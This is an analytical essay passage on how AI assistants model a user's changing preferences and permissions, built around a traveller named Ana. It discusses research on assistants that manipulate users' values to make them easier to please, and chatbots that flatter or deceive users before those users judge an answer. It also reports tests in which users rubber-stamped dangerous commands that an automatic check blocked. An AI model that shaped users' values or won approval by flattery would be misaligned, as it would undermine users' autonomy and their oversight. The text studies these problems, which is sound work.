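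For these reasons, the theorem has little bearing on Ana's bookings. It is more relevant to the idea of giving a powerful agent a finished model of someone's values and letting it maximise them. The theorem doesn't cover an approval-directed agent that scores actions directly, though this doesn't prove that such an agent is safe. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a little information can be useful if the agent optimises gently enough. They leave open how far an agent could avoid catastrophe by updating its objective as it goes.

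### Remedies

One remedy is to penalise uncertainty. Suppose a familiar hotel has a predicted value of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, while an unusual guesthouse has a predicted value of 3.0 with an error standard deviation of 2. The formula for expected true value gives 1.5 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.2 for the hotel and 3.0 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.6 for the guesthouse, so the assistant should book the hotel. A more pessimistic rule would subtract a further penalty, much as risk-averse planning considers the worst case.

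Developers can estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which pessimism and such ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes pessimism for choosing the best of many samples. But if all the models have learned to reward guest ratings instead of quiet, they will give the party hostel similar scores, and the penalty will be small.

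Limiting the search protects against mistakes that nobody has anticipated, but it also misses some good options. In the dormitory example, searching 100 listings is better than searching 10 or 1,000. The right limit depends on how often strange options occur, which the assistant's developers won't know in advance. They could find out by asking Ana to judge the top result from searches of different lengths, since they would learn little about top-ranked hotels from her judgments of random ones.

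Mixing shared and personal models should help with collapse. If Ana's personal model gives every hotel the same score, adding that score to the shared model's scores leaves the shared ranking unchanged. When her model does distinguish between hotels, it can move the ranking towards her taste. This is only a reasonable expectation, because the five selection methods that Zhang and He compared did not include such a mixture. Mixing offers no protection when the personal model is confidently wrong.

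None of these remedies deals with flattery, because the prediction that Ana will enjoy hearing she is right can be both certain and correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the user's profile out when a task calls for factual correction. Ana's assistant could use her profile to choose between hotels but leave it out when she asks whether forty minutes is enough to change planes in Munich.

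## When the person changes

Suppose Ana has taken the cheapest flight on almost every trip, and then pays €70 extra for a direct flight to Lisbon. Her assistant could ignore the booking, add an exception to its model of her, or rebuild the model. The right choice depends on why she paid extra.

### Four explanations for one booking

She may have been inconsistent, because she was tired or because the page made the direct flight look like a bargain. *Constructive Alignment* cites a classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures are equivalent. Her preference may also depend on context. She may always have paid for a direct flight when it would land late at night, which was rare on her earlier trips. Or she may have really changed, for example because two missed connections made her value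 a simple journey. Finally, the assistant may have changed her by listing direct flights first for months.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency | When the assistant repeats the question soon afterwards, she picks the cheaper flight |
| Context | She picks direct flights whenever she would land late, and cheap ones otherwise |
| Real change | She keeps picking direct flights, whatever the circumstances |
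| Change caused by the system | Travellers who see direct flights first come to prefer them, and similar travellers who don't see them first do not |

Repeated contrary choices distinguish a changed preference from inconsistency fairly quickly. Suppose Ana acts on her usual preference nine times in ten, and the assistant starts with a 5 per cent probability that her preference has reversed. After one contrary booking, the probability rises to 32 per cent. After two in a row it is 81 per cent, and after three it is 97 per cent. This assumes that the bookings are independent, which they are not if her employer paid for all three. In that case, they are evidence about what she does when someone else pays.

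*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a rule of this kind to build 200 user histories from more than a million social media events. It treated an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change. An explicit action, such as liking a post, added one point of support for a preference, and an implicit one, such as lingering over a post, added half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit. A short-term intent, such as interest in a city before a trip, needed only three points and could expire after the trip. Ana's assistant needs the same distinction so that it doesn't mistake two weeks of looking at Lisbon hotels for a lasting interest in Portugal. But if she takes ten flights a year, it can't wait for 20 bookings before updating her flight preferences.

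These histories are weak evidence about how individuals change. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws each artificial user's history from the pool. A shift from cooking videos to running videos might therefore come from two different people rather than from one person changing. Each history also covers only 30 days.

Change caused by the system is the hardest kind to identify, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A company could withhold a new ranking of flights from a random half of its customers and compare the two groups later. That would measure the ranking's average effect, but it wouldn't show whether Ana in particular would have come to like direct flights anyway. Asking Ana to choose can also change her preferences. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people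 came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. If the assistant asks Ana to choose between two hotels she hardly cares about, making the choice may partly create the preference that the assistant records.

### How often people change

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, each participant described a new experience she planned to have soon, named six of her preferences that it might affect, and rated them from 1 to 7. She rated them again at the next survey. The researchers counted an event as changing her preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, and 17.5 per cent of the 470 events they analysed did so. With a one-point threshold, the figure would have been 69.6 per cent.

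The 17.5 per cent includes an unknown amount of inconsistency in how people rate. If each rating had a 13 per cent chance of moving three points at random, about 18 per cent of events would meet the standard without any real change. People may be more consistent than that. Ratings around events that participants postponed or cancelled would be a natural check, but this estimate excludes them. Most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training, so the rate may not hold for other people.

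Serious illness is a harder case. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies of 5,711 patients. The studies covered preferences about life-sustaining treatment, place of death, or broader goals, such as whether to prioritize living longer or being more comfortable. In 10 of the 25, at least half the patients changed their preferences.

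The review counted a patient as changing if she gave a different answer even once, so a patient who changed her mind and then changed it back also counts. The result therefore depends on how often researchers asked. Suppose a patient has a stable preference but gives the opposite answer one time in ten. With two assessments, there is an 18 per cent chance that her answers differ. With four it is 34 per cent, and with seven, the most in any of the studies, it is 52 per cent. Among the 15 studies that the reviewers rated good, each additional assessment was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

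Inconsistency probably doesn't explain everything, because the changes were related to patients' circumstances. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment. In another, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Murali and colleagues also cite a study outside their review in which researchers asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and mood.

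Study length had no detectable relationship with how many patients changed their preferences. If preferences mainly drifted in one direction, longer studies should have found more change, so the result fits fluctuation better than steady drift. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only 15 studies, and Murali and colleagues call their regression exploratory.

A stored model has to handle lasting drift in a patient's values differently from temporary fluctuation. It can handle drift by giving more weight to recent answers, but to handle fluctuation it needs information about her state when she answered and her state now. A record that she refused a ventilator is more useful if it also shows that she was in severe pain and expected to die within weeks. Her state also matters for substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided, because her recorded answers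 may come from an unusual day.

An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal either problem if all the answers come from the same week. Suppose a model predicts yes-or-no answers with 90 per cent accuracy when its developers build it, and a year later 20 per cent of the true answers have reversed. If the model was originally as accurate on those answers as on the rest, its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent. The developers would have to collect new answers to detect the drop.

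Recording wishes more carefully may not help much. Murali and colleagues found no clear evidence that advance care planning, in which patients discuss and document what they want, made preferences more stable. They recommend using it to prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise, and relying less on what the patient said earlier.

### How well assistants keep up

Li and colleagues used their human data to set the rate at which users' preferences change in a test for language models. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In some conversations, a user mentions a life event without saying how it changed what she wants. For example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. The model reads the whole history and has to choose which of five replies suits the user now. If her preference has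 changed, one of the five suits her old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly.

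All 25 models were less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that had not, but the difference was small. Average accuracy was 25.1 per cent for changed preferences and 27.9 per cent for unchanged ones. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in working out what a user wants, whether or not it has changed.

A follow-up test gives better evidence that the models fail specifically at updating. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations. Astra scored 27.0 per cent and Argon 58.0 per cent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated her new preference raised Astra's score by 22 percentage points and Argon's by 11. The models could use the new preference when it was stated, but often failed to infer it from the event.

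Standard memory tools don't solve this, because they search for text that resembles the question. If Ana writes that she has hurt her back, a search for "which seat does she like?" is unlikely to find that message. In the benchmark, a keyword search retrieved the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of questions, slightly less often than random selection would have. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about ten points lower on changed preferences when it had only the search results. Astra and Argon also did worse when they answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations.

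It isn't clear that an assistant should make such inferences as readily as the benchmark requires. A language model invented each life event together with the new preference, so the preference tends to follow from the event. When three annotators saw the event and the old preference, a majority picked the intended new preference for 87 per cent of 60 questions. The effects of real events are less predictable. In the human study, more than four in five events did not produce a change of the size the researchers were looking for, while 59 per cent of the benchmark's questions concern a changed preference. A model that assumed change after every event could do well on the benchmark and badly with real people. If Ana mentions her back, her assistant has a reason to ask about seats, but not much reason to start buying business class.

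*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could act on changing preferences. The agents ordered deliveries, booked travel and arranged purchases for 56 simulated users, who gained, dropped or modified preferences between tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50.3 per cent of attempts when it could read the full history. That fell to 45.4 per cent when it kept its own notes and to 43.0 per cent when it used a search tool.

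Even when the researchers gave the agents each user's true preferences, DeepSeek's models succeeded only 52.7 per cent of the time and Claude's 51.2 per cent. Up-to-date knowledge of a user's preferences therefore removes only some of the errors. Claude's models averaged 46.0 per cent on tasks that required personal knowledge, but 27.4 per cent when the right choice also depended on a circumstance the agent had to discover by asking the user or by looking. An agent might have a record that Ana pays for direct flights when she lands late, and still not check the arrival time.

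### When the system moves the person

The assistant can cause Ana's changes as well as track them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, to cover this influence. A Markov decision process has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a single reward function that scores what happens.

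In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person's evaluative state is part of the world. This state, written θ, includes anything that affects how she judges events, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the external situation:

P(next situation, next θ | situation, θ, action)

Suppose Ana wants to fly less. If her assistant left her alone, she would rate each month of her travel 5 out of 10. It could instead send her tempting weekend offers until she became a keen flyer. She would then give a 9 to each month of frequent flying and a 3 to a month of the quieter life she would have had otherwise. Her present self would give a month of frequent flying a 2.

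| | Rated by Ana now | Rated by Ana after influence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant leaves her alone | 5 | 3 |
| Assistant influences her | 2 | 9 |

Each Ana prefers the life that goes with her own values. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Christiano's answer to flattery was to compare actions within a single mood. That doesn't help here because the two Anas rank the outcomes in opposite orders, so the system has to decide which of them to serve.

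Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. The results below assume that she would not change without the assistant, and that one month of offers is enough to change her.

| Notion of alignment | Whose ratings count | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana as she is in each month | Influences her, if it plans two or more months ahead |
| Final reward | Ana as she is at the end | Influences her |
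| Initial reward | Ana as she is at the start | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Ana as she would have been without the assistant | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana as she is in each month, but the assistant may not alter how her values develop | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | Ana now, for this month only | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | One version of Ana that somebody has chosen | Depends on the version |
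| ParetoUD | Every Ana she could become, each with a veto | Leaves her alone |

Real-time reward scores each month by the judgment of the person living through it, which gives the assistant a reason to make Ana easier to please. In the first month she still wants to fly less, so she rates the offers 2. By the second month she has changed, and she rates her travel 9. The total is 11, compared with 10 for leaving her alone, and the advantage grows every month after that. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are optimising something close to real-time reward.

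Under final reward, even the first month no longer counts against the offers, because the keen flyer judges the whole period, including the offers that changed her, and gives it 9 throughout. The usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons is similar, since people judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is one way to understand flattery and deception by chatbots, which can win a person over before she judges the answer.

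Initial reward protects Ana in this example only because she starts with the resolution. Suppose she had been a keen flyer when she set up the assistant, and a year later decided to fly less. The assistant would still score everything by the keen flyer's standards, so it would have a reason to talk her out of her decision. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the model on her latest views may not help, because if the assistant succeeds, she will sincerely say she wants to keep flying.

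An assistant that maximizes a person's initial reward, judging outcomes by the values they started with, can still change those values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. He would come to hate a poet's life if he lived it, but his original self rates it very highly, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

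Natural shifts reward avoids some lock-in because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway. If Ana would have lost interest in flying even without the assistant, her new values are used to score later months. But this reward never gives credit for her becoming wiser with the assistant's help. It also fails Derek, who would have kept longing to be a poet without the assistant. Privileged reward fails him too if someone treats the ambitious Derek as the true one, and any other choice needs a justification that the ratings don't provide.

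The constrained version rules out all influence, including good influence. The assistant could not tell Ana about a night train if riding it would make her fonder of trains. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined, doing nothing was the only optimal course under this rule.

A myopic assistant has no reason to change Ana for a later benefit, because it ignores every month after this one. It may still change her by accident. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less later, and a myopic system doesn't take that into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon lets a system account for such harms, but it also lets the system benefit from slower forms of influence. A myopic assistant is also bad at tasks that require thinking several steps ahead, such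 as planning a trip.

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires every version of the person to rate the assistant's behaviour at least as highly as having it do nothing. Among the options that pass, the assistant picks one that it can't improve on for any version without doing worse for another. The weekend offers fail because Ana's present self rates them 2, compared with 5 for doing nothing. Telling her about the night train might raise her present self's rating from 5 to 6 and the keen flyer's from 3 to 4, so it would pass even if it changed her a little.

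This rule seems the best of the eight for an assistant that has no clear permission to influence anyone. It also doesn't require comparing one self's 9 with another self's 5, which may not be on the same scale. The drawback is that every self the assistant could produce has a veto. If the assistant could turn Ana into someone who hated trains, that possible Ana would block the night train, although she will probably never exist. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings the rule would permit only inaction.

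Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Doing nothing is also hard to define for a real assistant, because it has to list flights in some order, and any order may affect what Ana comes to like.

Suppose Ana is afraid of water. Her present self would rate a month of swimming 2, and a self that had overcome the fear would rate it 9. These ratings are the same as before, so a rule that uses only the ratings can't tell the two cases apart, but many people would want the assistant to encourage her in this one. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story around one of their examples while keeping the mathematics the same.

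### Judging how the change comes about

*Constructive Alignment* argues that any system people interact with regularly will shape what they want, so developers should regulate that influence. It proposes that a person's values should change in a way that is coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation, and empowering when the future is uncertain.

These conditions can separate cases that have the same ratings, because they use information that the ratings lack. If the weekend offers hid the baggage fees, or arrived late at night because Ana's resolve is weakest then, they would fail the knowledge or manipulation condition, whatever she later thought of them. Swimming lessons that she could stop at any time would probably pass.

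These conditions help less when the influence is honest. Suppose Ana asks for holiday ideas, and the assistant shows her weekend trips, described accurately with their full cost and emissions. She takes one, enjoys it, and within a year is a keen flyer. The process meets most of the conditions: she can explain her new values, nobody deceived her, and she could go back to her old habits. But whether she endorses the change on reflection still depends on which Ana reflects. After an afternoon's thought, the Ana who asked for ideas would probably reject it and the later Ana would approve, so the original disagreement remains.

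Trying to control how someone's values develop is also dangerous. An assistant told to keep Ana's values coherent might treat a sudden change of heart as a fault to correct, but people sometimes have good reasons to break with their past. The conditions work better as limits on what the assistant may do than as a goal for it to pursue.

Another option is to ask Ana in advance which kinds of influence she wants. She could tell the assistant to suggest trains and never to tempt her with flights. This would settle many ordinary cases, but not all. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Both instructions cover exactly this situation, and whether the first still binds her depends partly on whether she can withdraw her earlier consent.

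### Choices that transform the chooser

People also change through their own choices, without a system pushing them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that a person can't rationally make some choices, such as whether to have a first child, in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much she would value it. She can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she becomes one, and the experience may also change what she values.

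A personal value model might avoid the first problem, because it could learn from thousands of people who resembled Ana before they had children instead of relying on her imagination. But the second problem would remain even if the model correctly predicted that she would rate her life 8 as a parent and 6 otherwise. She would give the 8 according to values she had acquired by having the child, and she may not hold those values now. If she chooses by the higher number, she is using the same rule under which the assistant should turn her into a keen flyer.

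Paul suggests that a person can choose by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. Some people describe such decisions this way, but it would be odd to ignore the evidence altogether. If most people in Ana's position came to regret their choice, she would have a good reason to hesitate, even if she were curious.

Ana's assistant can use the model most safely by reporting what it predicts and whose values each prediction reflects. The assistant could tell her that parents much like her are mostly glad of their choice, and that many say they now care about different things. It should not turn this into a single score for what Ana wants, because her present preferences may not settle the question.

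## Predicting which requests a person would allow

Most decisions an assistant faces are smaller than whether Ana should have a child, but they come up constantly. To book the Vienna trip, it may need her name, date of birth, passport number, calendar, card details and loyalty number. If three services each request all six, Ana could face 18 permission prompts for one trip.

A phone app can request permissions at installation, because its developers know what it will need, or at the moment of use, because it needs only a few things. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that neither approach suits an agent, which plans as it goes and may use many pieces of data in one task. Asking about each piece would undo the convenience of using one. They propose an assistant that learns from a person's past permission decisions and makes the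 next ones for her. Researchers had been predicting phone users' permission choices since the 2010s, but those systems could handle only a short, fixed list of data types.

### Learning from past permissions

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two for invalid answers. Participants imagined training a futuristic personal assistant. They read short scenarios in which the assistant received a task and listed the data it was requesting and the tool that would get each item. For each item, participants chose "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" or "No, never share". Each person answered 20 questions, and in five of them the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

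The prediction model combines a person's own history with that of similar people. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, is given a description of the person (age, education, use of AI, attitudes to privacy) and her earlier decisions, and predicts her next decision with a level of confidence. A second method, collaborative filtering, uses the records of people who made similar decisions. Ana, for example, shares her calendar but withholds her passport number. If people who do the same also tend to withhold their card details, the method predicts that she will too. The researchers added only the confident predictions from this second method to the language model's prompt. These covered 35 per cent of requests, and adding the rest made the results worse.

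The model was tested on questions it had not seen, and only "always" and "never" answers were counted as the truth. This left 7,563 decisions from 181 people, and 69.3 per cent of those decisions were "always share".

| What the model used | Accuracy | Refusals predicted as "allow" | Permissions predicted as "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it always predicts "allow" | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| A description of the person, no history | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
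| Decisions from 1–4 past queries | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| Full history, from 4–16 past queries | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Without any history, the model was less accurate than always predicting "allow", although it caught most refusals. The first one to four queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. One query can supply several decisions, because a task often needs several pieces of data. The language model reached 84.4 per cent accuracy with a person's own history alone, and adding other people's records through collaborative filtering raised this by only 0.7 points.

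This is a much larger benefit from personal data than Eldagla and colleagues found for chatbot answers, where it was close to zero. But the model may have learned only how readily each person says yes. Suppose, as an invented example, that six people in ten allow 95 per cent of requests and the other four allow 31 per cent. Together they allow about 69 per cent, as in the study, and a rule that predicts each person's most common answer would be right 85 per cent of the time. The model may have learned more than this, but it could have reached its reported accuracy without learning why someone shares one thing and withholds another.

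Some of the results fit this explanation. Accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7 per cent for the worst-predicted fifth, and the well-predicted users tended to allow requests at a similar rate in every area of life. One participant shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but refused in finance, shopping and social life. The model predicted only 49 per cent of that person's decisions correctly, apparently because it applied the pattern from one group of tasks to the other.

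Accuracy also depended on the type of data. The model was right 95.5 per cent of the time about travel destinations and 95.4 per cent about accommodation details, but only 59.1 per cent about payment details. People mostly agree about sharing a destination but disagree about sharing a card number, so Ana's assistant would be most accurate on the questions where it least needs to know her individual preferences.

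### Wrong permissions and wrong refusals

A wrong "allow" is usually worse than a wrong "deny". If the assistant sends Ana's passport number to a site she distrusts, she can't get it back, and she may never find out. A wrong "deny" typically interrupts her or delays a booking, which she can notice and fix.

The model wrongly predicted "allow" for 15.2 per cent of the requests that people refused, and "deny" for 14.8 per cent of those they allowed. Because people allowed more requests than they refused, this came to about 5 wrong "allow" predictions and 10 wrong "deny" predictions in every 100 decisions. The model was right 92.8 per cent of the time when it predicted "allow", but only about 72 per cent of the time when it predicted "deny". For payment details, it predicted "deny" for 87.5 per cent of the requests that people had allowed.

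Wu and colleagues raised the model's accuracy to 94.4 per cent by having it answer only when it was confident. However, it then answered just 25.9 per cent of requests and left the rest for the person to decide.

The share is even smaller if we count the answers that the test left out. When a task needed the data, participants chose "always share" about 34 per cent of the time and "never share" about 11 per cent. In the other cases, more than half, they told the assistant to ask again. If confident predictions cover 26 per cent of the remaining 45 per cent, they cover about 12 per cent of all decisions. In real use, an assistant would also receive requests that Ana wants to decide each time, and it wouldn't know in advance which ones they are. The study doesn't show how often it would confidently answer one of those for her.

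The answers may also include mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78 per cent of the time. Even when they had correctly marked it as unnecessary, they shared it 38 per cent of the time. A model trained on these answers will learn to share data that tasks don't need. Perhaps those participants didn't mind sharing it, but as with Ana's refundable tickets, we can't tell from people's choices whether they would endorse them.

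Participants also made these choices about an imaginary assistant, so their real bank details were not at risk. The session took about 18 minutes and opened with questions about their privacy concerns. Wu and colleagues describe the model as a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Predicting without past decisions

Asking people about themselves would be easier than waiting for a record of their decisions. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) tested whether language models can predict privacy decisions from people's descriptions of themselves. They used 9,400 answers from 1,000 people, 200 from each of five published studies, including Wu and colleagues'. They gave nine models some combination of each person's demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy, but none of the person's past decisions about sharing data.

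The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4 per cent of answers, compared with 36.3 per cent when it had no information about the person. Accuracy barely changed with larger models, longer reasoning or instructions to apply established theories of privacy, for example by weighing the benefits of disclosure against its risks.

Most of the questions had four or five possible answers, so 40 per cent is well above chance and isn't comparable with the 85 per cent from Wu and colleagues' two-way test. A rule that gives everyone the most common answer to each question is a more useful comparison, and it scored 48.8 per cent. On the agent-permission questions, the rule scored 54.0 per cent and Gemini scored 42.7. Flemings and Annavaram warn that this comparison is uneven because the rule was based on everyone's answers, including those of the person being predicted. Still, the results suggest that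 knowing how other people answered a question helps predict a person's answer more than a description of that person does.

They also report that stated privacy attitudes often predicted decisions less well than experience with AI did, and attribute this to the "privacy paradox", the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. The evidence for that explanation is thin. For Gemini 3 Flash, attitudes alone gave 38.6 per cent accuracy and experience alone gave 39.3, while for Gemma 4 31B attitudes did better. It is probably safer to conclude that neither helps much. If Ana says that privacy is very important to her, her answer does little to help her assistant predict whether she would let an airline see her calendar.

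The people who used AI most were among the hardest to predict. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models inferred a willingness to share from familiarity with AI, when these users were often more restrictive. This is a particular problem for a permission assistant because its first customers are likely to be heavy AI users.

### When approval is a habit

If past decisions are the best evidence, the obvious source is the log of permission prompts that every agent already produces. Claude Code, a programming agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, has a very large one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval.

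Suppose a user is asked to approve 1,000 requests and refuses 30. A predictor that always answers "approve" would be 97 per cent accurate but would miss every refusal. A second predictor that catches 20 of the refusals but wrongly blocks 40 approved requests would be only 95 per cent accurate, although it is the more useful of the two if the aim is to stop requests the user would refuse. Accuracy alone can hide this difference, so developers also need to report the share of refusals a model catches and the share of approvals it wrongly blocks.

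A better measure doesn't help if people approve requests without reading them. Suppose Ana also approves 97 per cent of prompts. If she reads them all, she objects to 3 per cent of requests. But if she reads one in five and approves the rest unread, she must refuse 15 per cent of those she reads, since 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. If the unread prompts are similar, she would object to 15 requests in every 100 and has approved 12 of those 15 without looking. The log is the same in both cases. A model fitted to it would predict her next click very well, but in the second case it would treat most of the requests she objects to as acceptable to her.

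Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks many users approve them by reflex. The figure for plans shows that users are willing to say no, but it doesn't by itself measure habit, because a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a single command does.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, without knowing which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, which reviews each action in place of the user, blocked the command in 937 cases, or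 89 per cent.

The decline suggests that habit matters, since a command that is hard to recognise should be about equally hard at any point in a session. But testers who got through more prompts may also have been hastier from the start. People might be more careful with their own projects than in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. The figures are also the company's own, and it published them to explain why it was making the check the default.

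The check doesn't replace a personal value model, because it tests whether an action is dangerous, not whether a particular person would allow it. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A similar check might stop Ana's assistant from wiping her laptop. It wouldn't be meant to stop the assistant from sharing her holiday dates with a colleague, which is harmless by most standards but which Ana might refuse.

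Habit can also reduce the evidence available to a model. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point either used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. After such a click, the log contains no further refusals, and a model could easily treat their absence as approval. Ana's developers would learn more from a few decisions she had clearly thought about. They could, for example, meet with her each month, show her ten approvals from the month before and ask which she would now take back.

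### Reusing a permission within limits

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to apply each answer to more requests, rather than predict new answers. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a system that reuses a person's consent only within limits she has set. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools such as email and file storage.

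With an ordinary "Always Allow" button, a person who lets a file tool read one folder may also have let it read, or delete, everything else. ConLeash instead describes each request by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the tool will do (read, write, delete or run a program). A new request goes through automatically only if it stays within an earlier permission on all four counts. Suppose Ana has said that her assistant may always read ordinary files in her travel folder:

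| Next request | What goes beyond her permission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another itinerary in the folder | Nothing | Goes ahead |
| Read a payslip in a different folder | Source and sensitivity | Asks Ana |
| Read a passport scan in the travel folder | Sensitivity | Asks Ana |
| Delete an old itinerary | Action | Asks Ana |
| Email an itinerary to a hotel | Destination and action | Asks Ana |

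When the system asks for permission, Ana can choose how much to allow, such as this file, this folder, or this folder and everything inside it. She can also write a rule in plain language, such as "never send my passport to anyone but an airline", and the system blocks any request that it recognises as breaking the rule, whatever else she has allowed. A language model classifies each request, and a fixed program compares the result with her permissions. The program's authority comes from the permissions she gave, not from an estimate of how likely she is to agree. This difference matters if consent is an act and not a state of mind.

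Li and colleagues replayed 1,435 tool calls from 50 real work sessions by six developers. By their count, 291 calls went beyond what the developer had permitted, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. An ordinary "Always Allow" setting caught none, because it never prompts the user again. But they identified the 291 calls using ConLeash's own definition of a limit. The result therefore shows that ConLeash applies its definition consistently, but is weaker evidence that the definition matches what the developers would have minded.

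Sixteen people also tested ConLeash, each completing three tasks with it and three with ordinary permission buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3 per cent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 per cent with the ordinary buttons, presumably because a limited permission felt safer to give. ConLeash let 41.9 per cent of tool calls through without a prompt, based on earlier answers. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. In three further tasks, participants wrote 48 rules, and the system enforced all but three, which were too vague for it to interpret, such as "don't touch my photos".

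Sixteen people is a very small sample. Even if they were typical users, 15 out of 16 would be compatible with a true preference rate anywhere from about 70 per cent to nearly 100. More than half of them used AI agents every day. One of the researchers also moderated each session by video call, which may have encouraged kind answers. The study measured which options people chose and how they rated them, but not whether ConLeash led them to refuse more of the requests they would have regretted.

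Habit remains a problem. Before the study, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Someone who clicks by reflex can choose the broadest option as easily as the narrowest. The damage is limited, though, because carelessly granting permission to read the travel folder doesn't let the assistant delete the files in it.

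Ana's assistant could use this method, without a model of her, for the many requests that repeat something she has already allowed. But an earlier permission doesn't cover the first request of a new kind, such as a Viennese hotel's request for a copy of her passport before she arrives. The assistant then has to interrupt her or rely on a prediction of what she would say.

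## When to act on a prediction and when to ask

A hotel in Vienna has asked Ana for a copy of her passport, and her assistant's model predicts that she would agree to send one. Whether the assistant should send it or ask her first depends on the probability q that she would approve, the loss L to her if it sends the copy and she would not have approved, and the inconvenience c to her of being interrupted.

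If the assistant acts without asking, its mistakes cost Ana (1 − q)L on average. If it asks, and she always answers correctly, it makes no mistakes but she pays c every time. It should therefore act without asking only if

(1 − q)L < c

If a question takes €1 worth of Ana's attention and a mistake would cost her €50, the assistant should act without asking only when the probability that she would approve is above 98 per cent. If a mistake would cost her €500, the probability must be above 99.8 per cent. The assistant can also do nothing, which is best when neither acting nor asking is worthwhile. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Ana wants a seat upgrade worth €5 to her, asking gains her €0.50 on average but takes €1 worth of her attention.

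Few models are that accurate. Wu and colleagues reached 94.4 per cent on permission requests by keeping only their model's confident predictions. Even if each of those predictions had a 94.4 per cent chance of being right, an assistant could act without asking only when a mistake costs less than about 18 times as much as a question (1 / 0.056). If a question costs €1, the limit is about €18, so the assistant might choose a seat without asking, but not make a decision about a passport.

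### Careless answers

People also approve things they would object to if they read carefully. If Ana catches only a fraction k of the bad requests, a question prevents only that fraction of the losses, and the condition becomes

(1 − q)kL < c

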